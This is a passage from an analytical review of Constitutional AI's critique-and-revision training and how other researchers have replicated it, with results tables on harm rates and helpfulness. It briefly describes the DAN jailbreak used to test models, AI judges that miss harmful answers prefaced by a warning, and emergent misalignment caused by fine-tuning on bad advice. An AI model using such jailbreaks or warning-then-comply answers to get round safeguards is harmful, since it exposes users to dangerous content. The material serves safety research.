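Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for correct and incorrect answers, and measures both outcomes in real models. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right by itself. When it tried again with Mistral's worked solutions in view, it corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral started at 34.6%, and with Llama's solutions in view it corrected 263 answers, spoiled 10, and reached 85.2%. Starting accuracy explains only part of this difference, because Llama also repaired a smaller share of its errors and spoiled a larger share of its correct answers. But the condition is stricter for models that start out more accurate. For a second attempt to help, the repair rate must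 be more than 3 times the spoil rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%.

The same pattern appears in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science reasoning. Across five models, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to spoil and more errors to fix.

### Why the formula has no term for critique accuracy

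The formula includes the quality of the first answers and the effects of revision, but not the accuracy of the critiques, so a wrong critique matters only if it lowers the repair rate or raises the spoil rate.

Models can repair errors that they fail to identify. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. Revising a solution gives a model another attempt at the problem, which can succeed even if the model hasn't correctly identified what went wrong.

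Wrong critiques do more damage when the original answer is good. In 69.6% of the cases in *MatSciBench* where a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, it began by falsely claiming there was an error. Critique accuracy should therefore matter much more to a developer who revises mostly good answers than it did to Anthropic, whose model gave relatively few good answers to begin with.

The repair and spoil rates also tend to move together. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports a trade-off between keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones when researchers change a model's instructions. Anthropic's critique requests often presumed that the answer was harmful, which probably raised both rates. Such requests can be a good choice when most answers are harmful but a bad one when few are. If 60% of answers are harmful, raising both rates by one percentage point removes 6 harmful answers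 per 1,000 and adds 4. If 2% are harmful, it removes 0.2 and adds 9.8.

### Repeating the revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend this reasoning to several rounds. If the repair and spoil rates stay constant, their result implies that the share of harmful answers after t rounds is

h* + (1 − f − d)ᵗ (h₀ − h*), where h* = d / (f + d).

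Here h₀ is the share at the start and h* is the break-even point from before. Repeated revision moves every set of answers towards h*, from above or below. The table continues the two invented cases.

| Round | Starting at 60% harmful | Starting at 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.20% | 3.24% |
| 2 | 4.22% | 3.39% |
| 3 | 3.51% | 3.41% |
| 4 | 3.42% | 3.41% |

The researchers' formula closely matched the results of five rounds of self-correction on eight standard tests, including arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. When the researchers changed the models' starting accuracy, the models still ended at about the same level.

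The rates are less likely to stay constant for harmful text. Answers that are still harmful after one revision are probably the hardest to repair, so the repair rate should fall in later rounds and leave more harm than the table shows. That would fit the harm Delage and colleagues still found after four rounds.

The calculation also shows a drawback of training on every revision rather than only the last. In the first case, an average of 5.3% of revisions across the four rounds are harmful, compared with 3.4% in the fourth round alone, and a model trained on all of them would learn the higher rate.

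### What the formula assumes

The formula gives every harmful answer the same weight. In practice, one working recipe for a weapon could matter more than a hundred rude jokes, and a reviser that fixes the jokes but misses the recipe would look very successful. Suppose that each answer spoiled by revision does w times as much damage as a repair prevents. The break-even point becomes

wd / (f + wd).

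With the same repair and spoil rates as before, it rises from 3.4% to 15% if w is 5 and falls to about 0.35% if w is 0.1. A w of 0.1 might suit a reviser that, at worst, makes good answers slightly preachy. The original formula does not count such answers, because they are not harmful.

The other main assumption is faithful imitation, where the trained model gives harmful answers at the same rate as its training data. Imitation could fall short if the model learns only part of the pattern or receives requests unlike those in the data. The model could also be safer than its data if it already tended to answer safely and the bad examples didn't remove that tendency.

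### Learning to answer without the instructions

In Constitutional AI, a model can improve on its own first answer because it is shown a principle when it writes the revision, but not when it writes the first answer. Fine-tuning on the revision paired with the original prompt, without the principle, then teaches the model to answer as if the principle were present.

Askell and colleagues introduced this idea as context distillation in 2021. They began with a prompt made of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. A model behaved better with this prompt in view, but the prompt took up space and computing time in every conversation. They therefore trained a model without the prompt to match the predictions of the model with it. If C is the prompt and X is the text that follows, the training minimises

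D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and D_KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first.

For larger models, context distillation reduced the toxicity of generated text about as much as the prompt itself. It lost some of the prompt's benefit in conversation, where people preferred the model with the prompt about 53% of the time. Anthropic started its early RLHF chatbots from context-distilled models, but dropped that step for the models in the Constitutional AI paper. Bai and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning improved the models so much more that distillation added little.

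Intermediate text can also shape what a model learns without appearing in its training examples. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had a small model solve additions with written working, then trained it to give the answers directly. Its accuracy without working rose from 0% to 94.7%. In another experiment, on 8-digit additions, accuracy rose only from 1% to 17%, so training does not always preserve all the accuracy gained from the working. Critiques in Constitutional AI are similarly used to produce the revisions but left out of the training examples.

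*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with a safety prompt for detecting hate speech. In ordinary context distillation, the student learns from text that a teacher writes with the prompt in view. In the on-policy version, the student writes the text itself, without the prompt, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher and student were the same size. The table shows accuracy on 500 test items.

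| Model | No prompt | Safety prompt in view | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Ordinary distillation is the closer match to Anthropic's method, because SL-CAI also learned from finished text by another model. Training on many examples may average out some of the teacher's random mistakes, which could explain the extra gain, though Ye and colleagues did not test this. Classifying hate speech is a narrower task than responding to hostile users, so the result may not carry over.

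Other models imitate less well. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) wrote short constitutions describing an AI that prefers modest, reliable gains to large gambles. All four of their models followed the constitution when it was in their context. After on-policy distillation, the two Gemma models behaved about as cautiously without it as with it, but the two Qwen models improved much less. A constitution can therefore work well as an instruction and still be hard to train into a particular model.

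Researchers can measure the repair rate before training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines a "teacher flip rate", or how often adding a safety instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, and uses it to choose instructions for distillation. This rate is close to f in the formula, but choosing instructions by f alone makes sense only when most answers are unsafe. Otherwise a developer also needs to know how many good answers each instruction spoils.

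The instructions also affect how much the model can learn. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that training with a step-by-step critique of a model's solution gave results 5.27 percentage points better than training with the reference solution. Good critiques can therefore help when they lead to better text, even though the formula doesn't count them separately.

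Some recent methods also limit the influence of bad revisions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to produce its post-feedback answer on the first attempt, which "compiles away" the need for feedback. Its training objective weights each revised answer by a measure of its quality, whereas Anthropic's supervised stage weighted every revision equally. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes having a model answer questions with a constitution in view, keeping only the answers and reasoning consistent with it, and then training the model on those answers with the constitution removed. Anthropic's supervised stage used the same form of distillation but without this check before training.

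### Replacing bad answers compared with deleting them

Anthropic did not train a model on the unrevised answers, so the 2022 experiment can't isolate the effect of replacing them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) ran a controlled test of replacement on a related problem. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

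Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. In other versions of the data, Epifano either deleted a random selection of the bad answers or had another model rewrite them correctly. Epifano trained three models on each version, all for the same number of steps. The trained models then answered 56 open questions 20 times each. The table shows the share of coherent answers that an AI judge rated as misaligned.

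| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

When Epifano changed a quarter of the bad answers, rewriting them beat deleting them by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). Deletion alone had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. When 10% of the bad answers were changed, the gap between rewriting and deletion could also be due to chance.

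Deletion may have achieved so little partly because models imitate their training examples. After Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical answers, all the remaining medical answers were still bad. After rewriting, a quarter were good, so the model had examples of what to say instead. This can't be the whole explanation. Epifano also deleted the same quarter and added model-written answers about subjects such as bicycles and home improvement. That lowered the misaligned share to 21.8%, even though the remaining medical advice was all bad.

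Correct content seems to matter more than new wording. At the 10% level, Epifano had a model paraphrase the bad answers while keeping their false claims. Training on these paraphrases led to 29.6% misaligned answers, with no clear benefit. In the formula, a paraphrase is a revision with a repair rate near zero. Training on correct answers from the original data set led to 25.1%, about the same as training on the corrected rewrites.

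In another version, Epifano rewrote 685 examples drawn at random from the entire data set, about half of which were ordinary conversations. This is closer to Anthropic's practice of revising every answer to a red-team prompt, good or bad. The result was 25.7%, compared with 24.8% after rewriting 685 bad answers. Rewriting acceptable text did no obvious damage here, although three runs are too few to rule out a small effect.

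The main result is limited as evidence about Constitutional AI because a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the corrections, and most of them were good. Only 14 of the 1,712 corrections at the 25% level (0.8%) still counted as bad advice, though 7.9% failed a stricter test. Every answer selected for the main comparison was also bad to begin with, so the rewriter could not have made a good answer worse. The experiment supports replacing bad answers with mostly good ones, but it doesn't show how many bad replacements a model can tolerate. Epifano also trained only a small add-on to one layer of the network, and fuller training might give different results.

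### How many bad answers can a model tolerate?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about programming, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. They concluded that at least half the answers had to be correct for the models to perform well consistently. The table shows what share of programming answers were rated poor or dangerous, and what share of the finance models' answers to questions outside finance were misaligned.

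| Wrong answers in the training data | Poor or dangerous code | Misaligned, after obvious finance errors | Misaligned, after subtle finance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

When half the programming examples used to train GPT-4o were wrong, only 10% of the code it then wrote was poor or dangerous. If it had imitated the examples faithfully, we would expect a figure closer to 50%, although the judge's categories do not exactly match the labels on the training data. GPT-4o was already a capable assistant, and one pass through the data may not have been enough to change its existing behavior.

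Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of smaller amounts of bad data. They write in their abstract that 10–25% wrong answers "dramatically degrade" performance, but in their results section they describe the effect as insignificant. The programming figures support the results section, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave poor or dangerous code 4% of the time.

Other measures did get much worse. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave about 89 excellent finance answers in 100. That fell to 16 after training on data with 10% obvious errors, and to 17 with 50% obvious errors. The errors therefore can't explain most of the drop, which may come from the style of the training examples. The researchers couldn't directly separate these effects because they did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct answers.

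Their threshold of one half is not a general safety limit. When Epifano corrected half of the bad medical answers, the model still gave misaligned answers 14.1% of the time, whereas the GPT-4o finance models gave none with half their data wrong. SL-CAI started from a pretrained model, so it had even less earlier training in good behavior than either of these. Harmful revisions could have influenced it more than wrong answers influenced GPT-4o, even if they made up well under half of the data.

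## What happened when others repeated the training?

Since early 2024, other researchers have repeated the critique and revision procedure with open models of 7 to 123 billion parameters and trained models on the results. The trained models usually gave fewer harmful answers than the models without this training. The effect on helpfulness varied, and one model ended its answers with repeated polite goodbyes.

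Few of these experiments isolate the supervised stage. Most also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, DPO needs no separate preference model. When researchers test only the model after DPO, it is hard to separate the effect of imitating the revisions from the effect of training on the pairs.

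### Ten prompts and Mistral 7B

For its 2024 guide, Hugging Face took about 42,600 hostile prompts from Anthropic's public data and had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer them, criticise the answers and revise them under Anthropic's principles. The engineers used half of the results for supervised training and half for DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Like Anthropic, they started from a pretrained model (Mistral-7B) rather than the model that had written the revisions, and added ordinary helpful conversations to the training data. They don't describe checking the revisions for harm.

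The engineers tested the models on 10 prompts that were not in the training data, such as how to steal a neighbour's pet. The model trained on revisions avoided undesirable content on all 10, compared with 5 for a baseline trained without them. The engineers then added a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safeguards, which told the model to play a character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). With the jailbreak, the model trained on revisions avoided undesirable content on 5 prompts and the baseline on 1.

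The model scored the same in every test with supervised training alone as it did with DPO added, which suggests that the revisions were enough to produce the improvement. But DPO could not raise a score that was already 10 out of 10, and ten prompts are very few. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in five would still avoid harm on all ten prompts about 11% of the time. If two models were equally safe, a gap as large as 10 against 5 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and one as large as 5 against 1 about 14% of the time.

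The engineers measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers an AI judge scores from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the revision data raised the score from about 6.25 to 6.38. They think the score rose because Mistral-7B-Instruct was already a strong assistant and the new model picked up some of its helpfulness by imitating its revisions.

They also made a second data set with two principles rewritten to ask for sarcasm and humour. One revision in it mocks a user who wants to rob a convenience store, but still says it would be better to do it at night. A model trained on that example would learn both the joke and the advice.

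### Dropping the cases that looked harmless

In the same year, the AI safety course participant who had found the iPhone theft example and the check for misogyny also tried choosing principles to suit each answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct first labelled the problems in its answer from a fixed set, such as "illegal" or "racist", and the software favoured principles that matched those labels. The model found nothing wrong with its answers to about 60% of the 3,000 prompts. One version of the training data left those cases out, and another kept them with randomly chosen principles.

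The course participant then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct itself on each version, together with 800 ordinary conversations, and tested the resulting models on Hugging Face's 10 test prompts. These are the results after supervised training alone.

| Training data | Revisions | Harm avoided | Harm avoided under the jailbreak | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6.62 |
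| All cases, random principles | 3,000 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5.58 |
| Flagged cases only, matching principles | About 1,200 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5.35 |
| All cases, matching principles where flagged | 3,000 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5.74 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because the flagged cases were treated the same way in both. Leaving out the other 1,800 cases lowered resistance to the jailbreak from 9 out of 10 to 5 out of 10. One might expect the opposite if the original answers in those cases were harmless.

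The amount of data may explain the gap. Leaving out those cases cut the number of revisions by more than half and lowered their share of the training data from 79% to 60%. The labels may also have been unreliable. If the model overlooked harm in some of its answers, the discarded cases would have included successful repairs. With only ten prompts, the gap could also be due to chance.

One person judged all the answers by hand after finding AI judges too inaccurate. Claude Sonnet, for example, failed to flag some answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The model trained on all cases with random principles did slightly better with the jailbreak than without it, but only because of one answer about hacking wifi that was hard to classify.

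### Looping goodbyes in Llama 3-8B

Zhang repeated both stages of Constitutional AI in 2025 with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and used this version as the baseline. The instruction-tuned model answered hostile prompts from Anthropic's data, then criticised and revised its answers, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the final revisions. In the second stage, the resulting model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

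| Measure | Baseline | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts that drew a harmful answer | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first part | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second part | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Zhang tested only the model after DPO, so the results don't show whether the revisions caused the fall in harm or the loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Llama 3-8B, and its choices may have caused much of the change.

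The final model also ended some answers by repeating variations on "Have a great day! :)" and offers of further help. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions in the supervised training data. Zhang's explanation is that the model learned to repeat itself from these emojis and began repeating whole sentences too.

This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning treats every token in a revision as correct, including long runs of repeated smileys. Each repeated sentence also tends to make another repeat more likely. This might explain why MT-Bench scores fell mostly on the second turn, since a first answer that ends in a loop stays in the conversation while the model writes the next one.

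Zhang identified the cause by inspection and did not test it. A proper test would train the same model on the same revisions with the emojis removed. DPO, or training examples that failed to teach the model where an answer ends, could also have caused or worsened the loops. Zhang also suggests that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem because of its size. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Hugging Face reported no looping with a model slightly smaller than Zhang's.

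In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off fragments, first from the revisions and later from the pairs of answers for DPO. Training then ran smoothly in both stages. During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32% to 68%.

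Zhang took these curves as evidence that cleaning had prevented the collapse, but reported no results for harm, helpfulness or repetition in the finished model's answers. A smoothly falling training loss is weak evidence against looping, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Zhang also did no new run on uncleaned data, and the DPO stage used nearly twice as many pairs as before. It is therefore still unclear whether the cleaning works.

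Even if it does, this kind of cleaning would not make the revisions safe, because Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to preserve each answer's meaning and never to change whether it refused or complied.

### Training with and without critiques

Anthropic compared critiqued revisions with direct ones but never trained a model on direct revisions. Bevan (2024) did so in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, using Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and hostile prompts in eight languages. A version of the model with its refusals suppressed wrote the answers and revisions. Bevan then fine-tuned the pretrained version on 20,000 examples, 15% of them revisions and the rest general-purpose data, and then applied DPO. GPT-4o judged the answers to 600 new prompts.

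| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Version that wrote the revisions | 45% |
| Baseline, trained on general-purpose data only | 31% |
| Mistral's own safety-trained version | 25% |
| Trained on critiqued revisions | 25% |
| Trained on direct revisions | 14% |

With 600 prompts, the gap between 25% and 14% is far too large to be sampling error. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from Anthropic's results for small models, where critiques raised the harmlessness scores of the revisions.

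The most likely explanation is stray text in the revisions. Many began with comments such as "Sure, here's the revised response", and Bevan found these much more often in the data with critiques, for reasons that remain unclear. Worked examples and a program that searched for such phrases removed only some of the comments. If this explanation is right, the critiques did harm because they affected the format of the revisions, not because their advice was bad.

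Bevan's revision requests also named the type of harm, using labels that came with each prompt, so a direct revision started with information that a critique would normally supply. Anthropic drew its principles at random, so critiques may have had more to add in its setup.

The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret than the one between the two kinds of revision, because the baseline had no DPO stage. Part of its higher harm rate could come from that difference. Bevan did not measure helpfulness.

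### The supervised stage alone

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) ran the best test of the supervised stage in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They were studying how different constitutions shape a model's character, but they used no reinforcement learning or DPO and measured harm with HarmBench. They trained models under three constitutions. The first is a general set of principles based on Anthropic's. Under the second, based on Aristotle's ethics, the model should use its own moral judgement, and under the third it should serve goals set by people.

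The table shows the share of harmful requests with which each model complied. The comparison models had learned only from ordinary helpful examples.

| Model | Author of the revisions | No revisions | General | Own judgement | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | A model with 405 billion parameters | 94.2% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-Large (123 billion) | The same model | 35.0% | Not trained | 14.0% | 20.7% |
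| Qwen3.5-35B | The same model | 11.1% | Not trained | 9.3% | 15.4% |

Mistral-7B improved greatly after training on only 500 revisions and 500 helpful examples. Training on up to 1,000 more examples under the general constitution brought no clear further improvement. But a far larger model wrote the revisions, so Mistral-7B was learning from a stronger model rather than from its own flawed attempts.

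The Mistral-Large experiment is closer to Anthropic's. The model wrote, criticised and revised its own answers over three rounds, and Del Pinal and colleagues mention screening the ordinary helpful examples but not the revised answers. The comparison model was trained on the same 1,000 helpful examples without the revised answers, so the difference between the two models comes from adding them. Under the constitution based on the model's own judgement, compliance fell from 35% to 14%, far more than chance could explain. This is good evidence that supervised training on a model's own revisions can reduce harm without a second stage.

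The repeat experiment does not supply the control that Anthropic's experiment lacked, a model trained on the unrevised answers. Its starting point was also different, because Mistral-Large had already been trained as an assistant by its developer, whereas SL-CAI started from a pretrained model. HarmBench measures only compliance, so a model that refused every request would get the best possible score, 0%.

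The improvement varied by type of request. Mistral-Large's compliance with requests about chemical and biological weapons fell from 26.8% to 3.6%, but its compliance with misinformation requests fell from 72.3% to 44.6%. One would expect this difference if the model was worse at recognising misinformation when it revised, but Del Pinal and colleagues do not report how often the revisions failed.

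Qwen3.5-35B had little room to improve. The fall from 11.1% to 9.3% is about five answers out of 280, which could easily be chance.

### When the principles leave harm in

Del Pinal and colleagues also show that training on revisions can make a safe model less safe. They took the Mistral-7B model trained under the general constitution and trained it further on 500 examples, half of them ordinary and half revised. When the revisions were written under the service constitution, compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 26.2%. When they were written under the general constitution, compliance stayed at about 3%, so the extra training alone did not cause the rise. Elsewhere they report 8.3% for what they describe as the same starting model. That is a reason to distrust small differences, but the 22-point rise is much larger than this discrepancy.

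The reviser in this case had 405 billion parameters, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Under the service constitution, the model should accept guidance from users and not decide for itself which ends to pursue. The revisions may have followed those principles and still taught the model the wrong way to handle harmful requests.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Beyond Preferences*. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B with critiques, revisions and DPO, each under its own ten principles. They inferred one copy's principles from people's choices between pairs of answers, which gave a list largely about style. They drew the other's from people's stated reasons for such choices and from what people said they wanted from AI in general, including safety and fairness.

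On 100 hostile prompts, 37% of the first model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 11% of the second's. Both models scored about 62% on a test of general knowledge. Bell and colleagues did not test a model without this training, so they can't say whether the style-based principles reduced harm at all. Their experiment is therefore only a partial replication, but it suggests that the choice of principles can change the harm rate about threefold.

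### Why the cost in helpfulness varied

The training tended to make models less harmful, but the gains were smaller or absent where the starting model was already fairly safe or the principles suited the task poorly. Helpfulness changed inconsistently. MT-Bench scores rose slightly in Hugging Face's experiment, but fell by about 1 point in the course participant's and 0.6 points in Zhang's.

The starting models explain part of this. Hugging Face compared its model with a fairly weak baseline, and the revisions came from a better assistant. The course participant started with a model like that assistant and trained it further on its own revisions, so it had no stronger model to learn from and already had skills it could lose.

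The mix of data probably matters too. Hugging Face added the revisions to a full set of helpful conversations. In the course participant's main version, revisions made up 79% of the data. Zhang describes fine-tuning on revisions and mentions no helpful examples in that step. SL-CAI, which may also have learned mostly from revisions, lost helpfulness too. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the mix was responsible, but a developer could easily test it by varying only the proportion of revisions.

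Only Zhang reported looping, but not all the other experiments were set up to detect it. Del Pinal and colleagues, for example, cut Mistral-7B's answers off at 256 tokens and stopped generation early when the model began to write extra turns of conversation. The model's revisions in their experiment also show how polite endings can build up. In one example, the first revision of an answer about stealing a wallet is a short refusal. By the third round, the model had added an offer to explore "more positive goals". The final version ends with another offer of help, although the model's critique had already approved the answer without it.

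## Does the result hold beyond removing harmful text?

Removing harm from answers to red-team prompts is an unusually easy kind of revision. The harm is usually visible in the text, and declining and explaining why is a good reply to almost any such prompt, so a model could write an acceptable revision while ignoring its first answer and its critique.

Unlike harmful text, a wrong proof or a faulty program has no all-purpose repair. The model must find the particular mistake and supply the right step, and a wrong solution often looks much like a right one. A model that ignores its first answer is just solving the problem again. Suppose it gets 80 problems in 100 right, and its second attempts are independent of its first. On average, it will correct 16 of its 20 wrong answers and spoil 16 of its 80 right ones, so its score will stay at 80. Revision raises the score only if the model can tell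 which answers need changing, or if something in the first attempt helps with the second.

Capable models also get most routine problems right on the first attempt, so the break-even condition is much harder to meet than it was for Anthropic.

Harmful text isn't always easy to revise, though. Whether a text is misinformation depends on facts outside it, and when Del Pinal and colleagues trained Mistral-Large on its own revisions, it improved much less on misinformation than on weapons. Declining with a reason is also a poor answer to an ordinary request, so it works as a general way to revise responses only when the developer already knows the prompts are hostile.

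### Can models correct their own reasoning?

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They asked a model to answer a question, find problems with its answer, and then improve it. This is nearly Anthropic's cycle without the principles. The model got no outside feedback on whether its first answer was right.

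| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 initially got only 9 of 200 sampled arithmetic problems wrong, so revision could fix at most 9 answers but could make 191 correct answers wrong. The request to find problems was also worded as if there were some, like many of Anthropic's critique requests. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so a model that changed a correct answer could only change it to a wrong one.

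The models could repair some of their mistakes, but GPT-3.5's main weakness was in identifying which answers to leave unchanged. Its arithmetic score rose to 84.3% when Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to stop it from revising anything it had already got right.

By 2026, the blanket claim that models cannot correct their own answers no longer held, but the results still depended on how accurate the first answers were. Second attempts raised Llama-3.1-8B's low arithmetic score, but did more harm than good in *MatSciBench*, where the models had more right answers that a revision could make wrong.

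Models have had more success using their own judgement to choose between several attempts. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3 models wrote up to eight solutions to a problem, checked each one, and returned a solution that passed. They had no access to correct answers, tools or other outside help. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.3% to 68.0% on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from 39.3% to 45.3% on problems from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points on the same tests.

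This procedure can take 168 model calls per problem. No model rewrites anything, so it doesn't overturn the 2023 result about revision. It does show that a model's judgement of its own reasoning can be good enough to be useful, and a developer can apply the same judgement to the training data.

### Unchecked answers in mathematics, science and code

In their main experiment, Lee and Liang had Qwen3-4B write solutions to about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions, without giving it the answers. The same model then checked each solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real one, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was complete and correct. In the strictest version, the model wrote eight solutions per question and repeated each check five times, and a solution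 passed only if it passed every check all five times. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the first solution to pass for each question.

The solutions were fresh answers, with no critique or revision, so the experiment tests the value of checking and not the value of revising.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained on strictly filtered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
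| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

Unfiltered solutions made the model slightly worse at programming but better at mathematics and science. The strict filter did better on all six tests.

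Some of that advantage depends on having many solutions to choose from. When the model wrote only one solution per question, the strictest filter produced smaller average gains than no filter, by 0.9 points in mathematics and 0.7 in science. Lee and Liang explain that a strict filter can leave too little to train on. But in programming, the same filter turned an average loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 4.0.

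The improvement from unfiltered solutions is surprising, because a model that faithfully imitates its own answers should end up about as accurate as it began. The researchers discarded malformed solutions, such as those with unfinished reasoning or no final answer, as soon as the model wrote them, which may explain the improvement. Even the "unfiltered" data had therefore probably passed a mechanical check, unlike Anthropic's revisions. Training on unfiltered solutions also doesn't always make a model worse at programming. Lee and Liang cite another 2026 method, Simple Self-Distillation, which improved code generation by training a model on its own raw output.

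In mathematics, asking the model a single yes-or-no question about correctness, instead of using the three-part check, cut the average gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. Training on every solution that passed, instead of one per question, also cut the gain to 4.9 points. Lee and Liang suggest that the extra solutions were repetitive, gave too much weight to some questions or included weaker reasoning. Anthropic probably trained on all four revisions of each answer, which carries a similar risk.

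### Corrections to images

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Anthropic's method because it trains an image generator with critiques and revisions. The generator, Qwen-Image-2512, draws a picture from a written request. A separate vision model, which stays fixed during training, compares the picture with the request and notes any faults. If the request was for two sinks and the picture has one, a language model rewrites the request to ask explicitly for two sinks, side by side.

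A copy of the generator then acts as the teacher and receives the rewritten request, while the student receives only the original. As the student turns random noise into a picture, it learns to match the teacher's prediction at selected steps, rather than learning from a finished, corrected picture. This is a form of on-policy context distillation.

In some training runs, the generator drew a new picture from the rewritten request, and the researchers used the correction only if the critic accepted that picture as a match for the *original* request. The table shows results from runs without this check, rated out of 10 by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GenEval tests objects, counts, colours and positions, and GenEval2 combines more of these requirements in each request. The last column covers pictures that must contain specified words.

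| Training updates | GenEval | GenEval2 | Words in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 6.23 | 9.40 |
| 40 | 9.13 | 6.28 | 9.31 |
| 80 | 9.13 | 6.32 | 9.36 |
| 120 | 9.32 | 6.36 | 9.30 |
| 160 | 9.42 | 6.32 | 9.38 |
| 200 | 9.57 | 6.45 | 9.37 |

GenEval scores improved steadily, GenEval2 scores dipped once, and the ratings for words fluctuated and ended slightly below where they started. Wu and colleagues take this as a reason to verify corrections, because a rewritten request doesn't guarantee a better picture.

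The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The dip on GenEval2 is only 0.04 points out of 10. The columns also seem to come from runs with different critics, since the final GenEval rating matches the run with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen critic and the final GenEval2 rating matches the run with GPT-5.6-Luna, a stronger OpenAI model. The difference between the tests may therefore not be due to the tasks alone.

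The choice of critic mattered on GenEval2. On its 0-to-100 scale, unverified training with the Qwen critic changed the score from 32.86 to 32.37, while unverified training with Luna raised it from 32.97 to 35.53. By contrast, in the 2026 study of critic and refiner sizes, the critic's size mattered much less than the refiner's.

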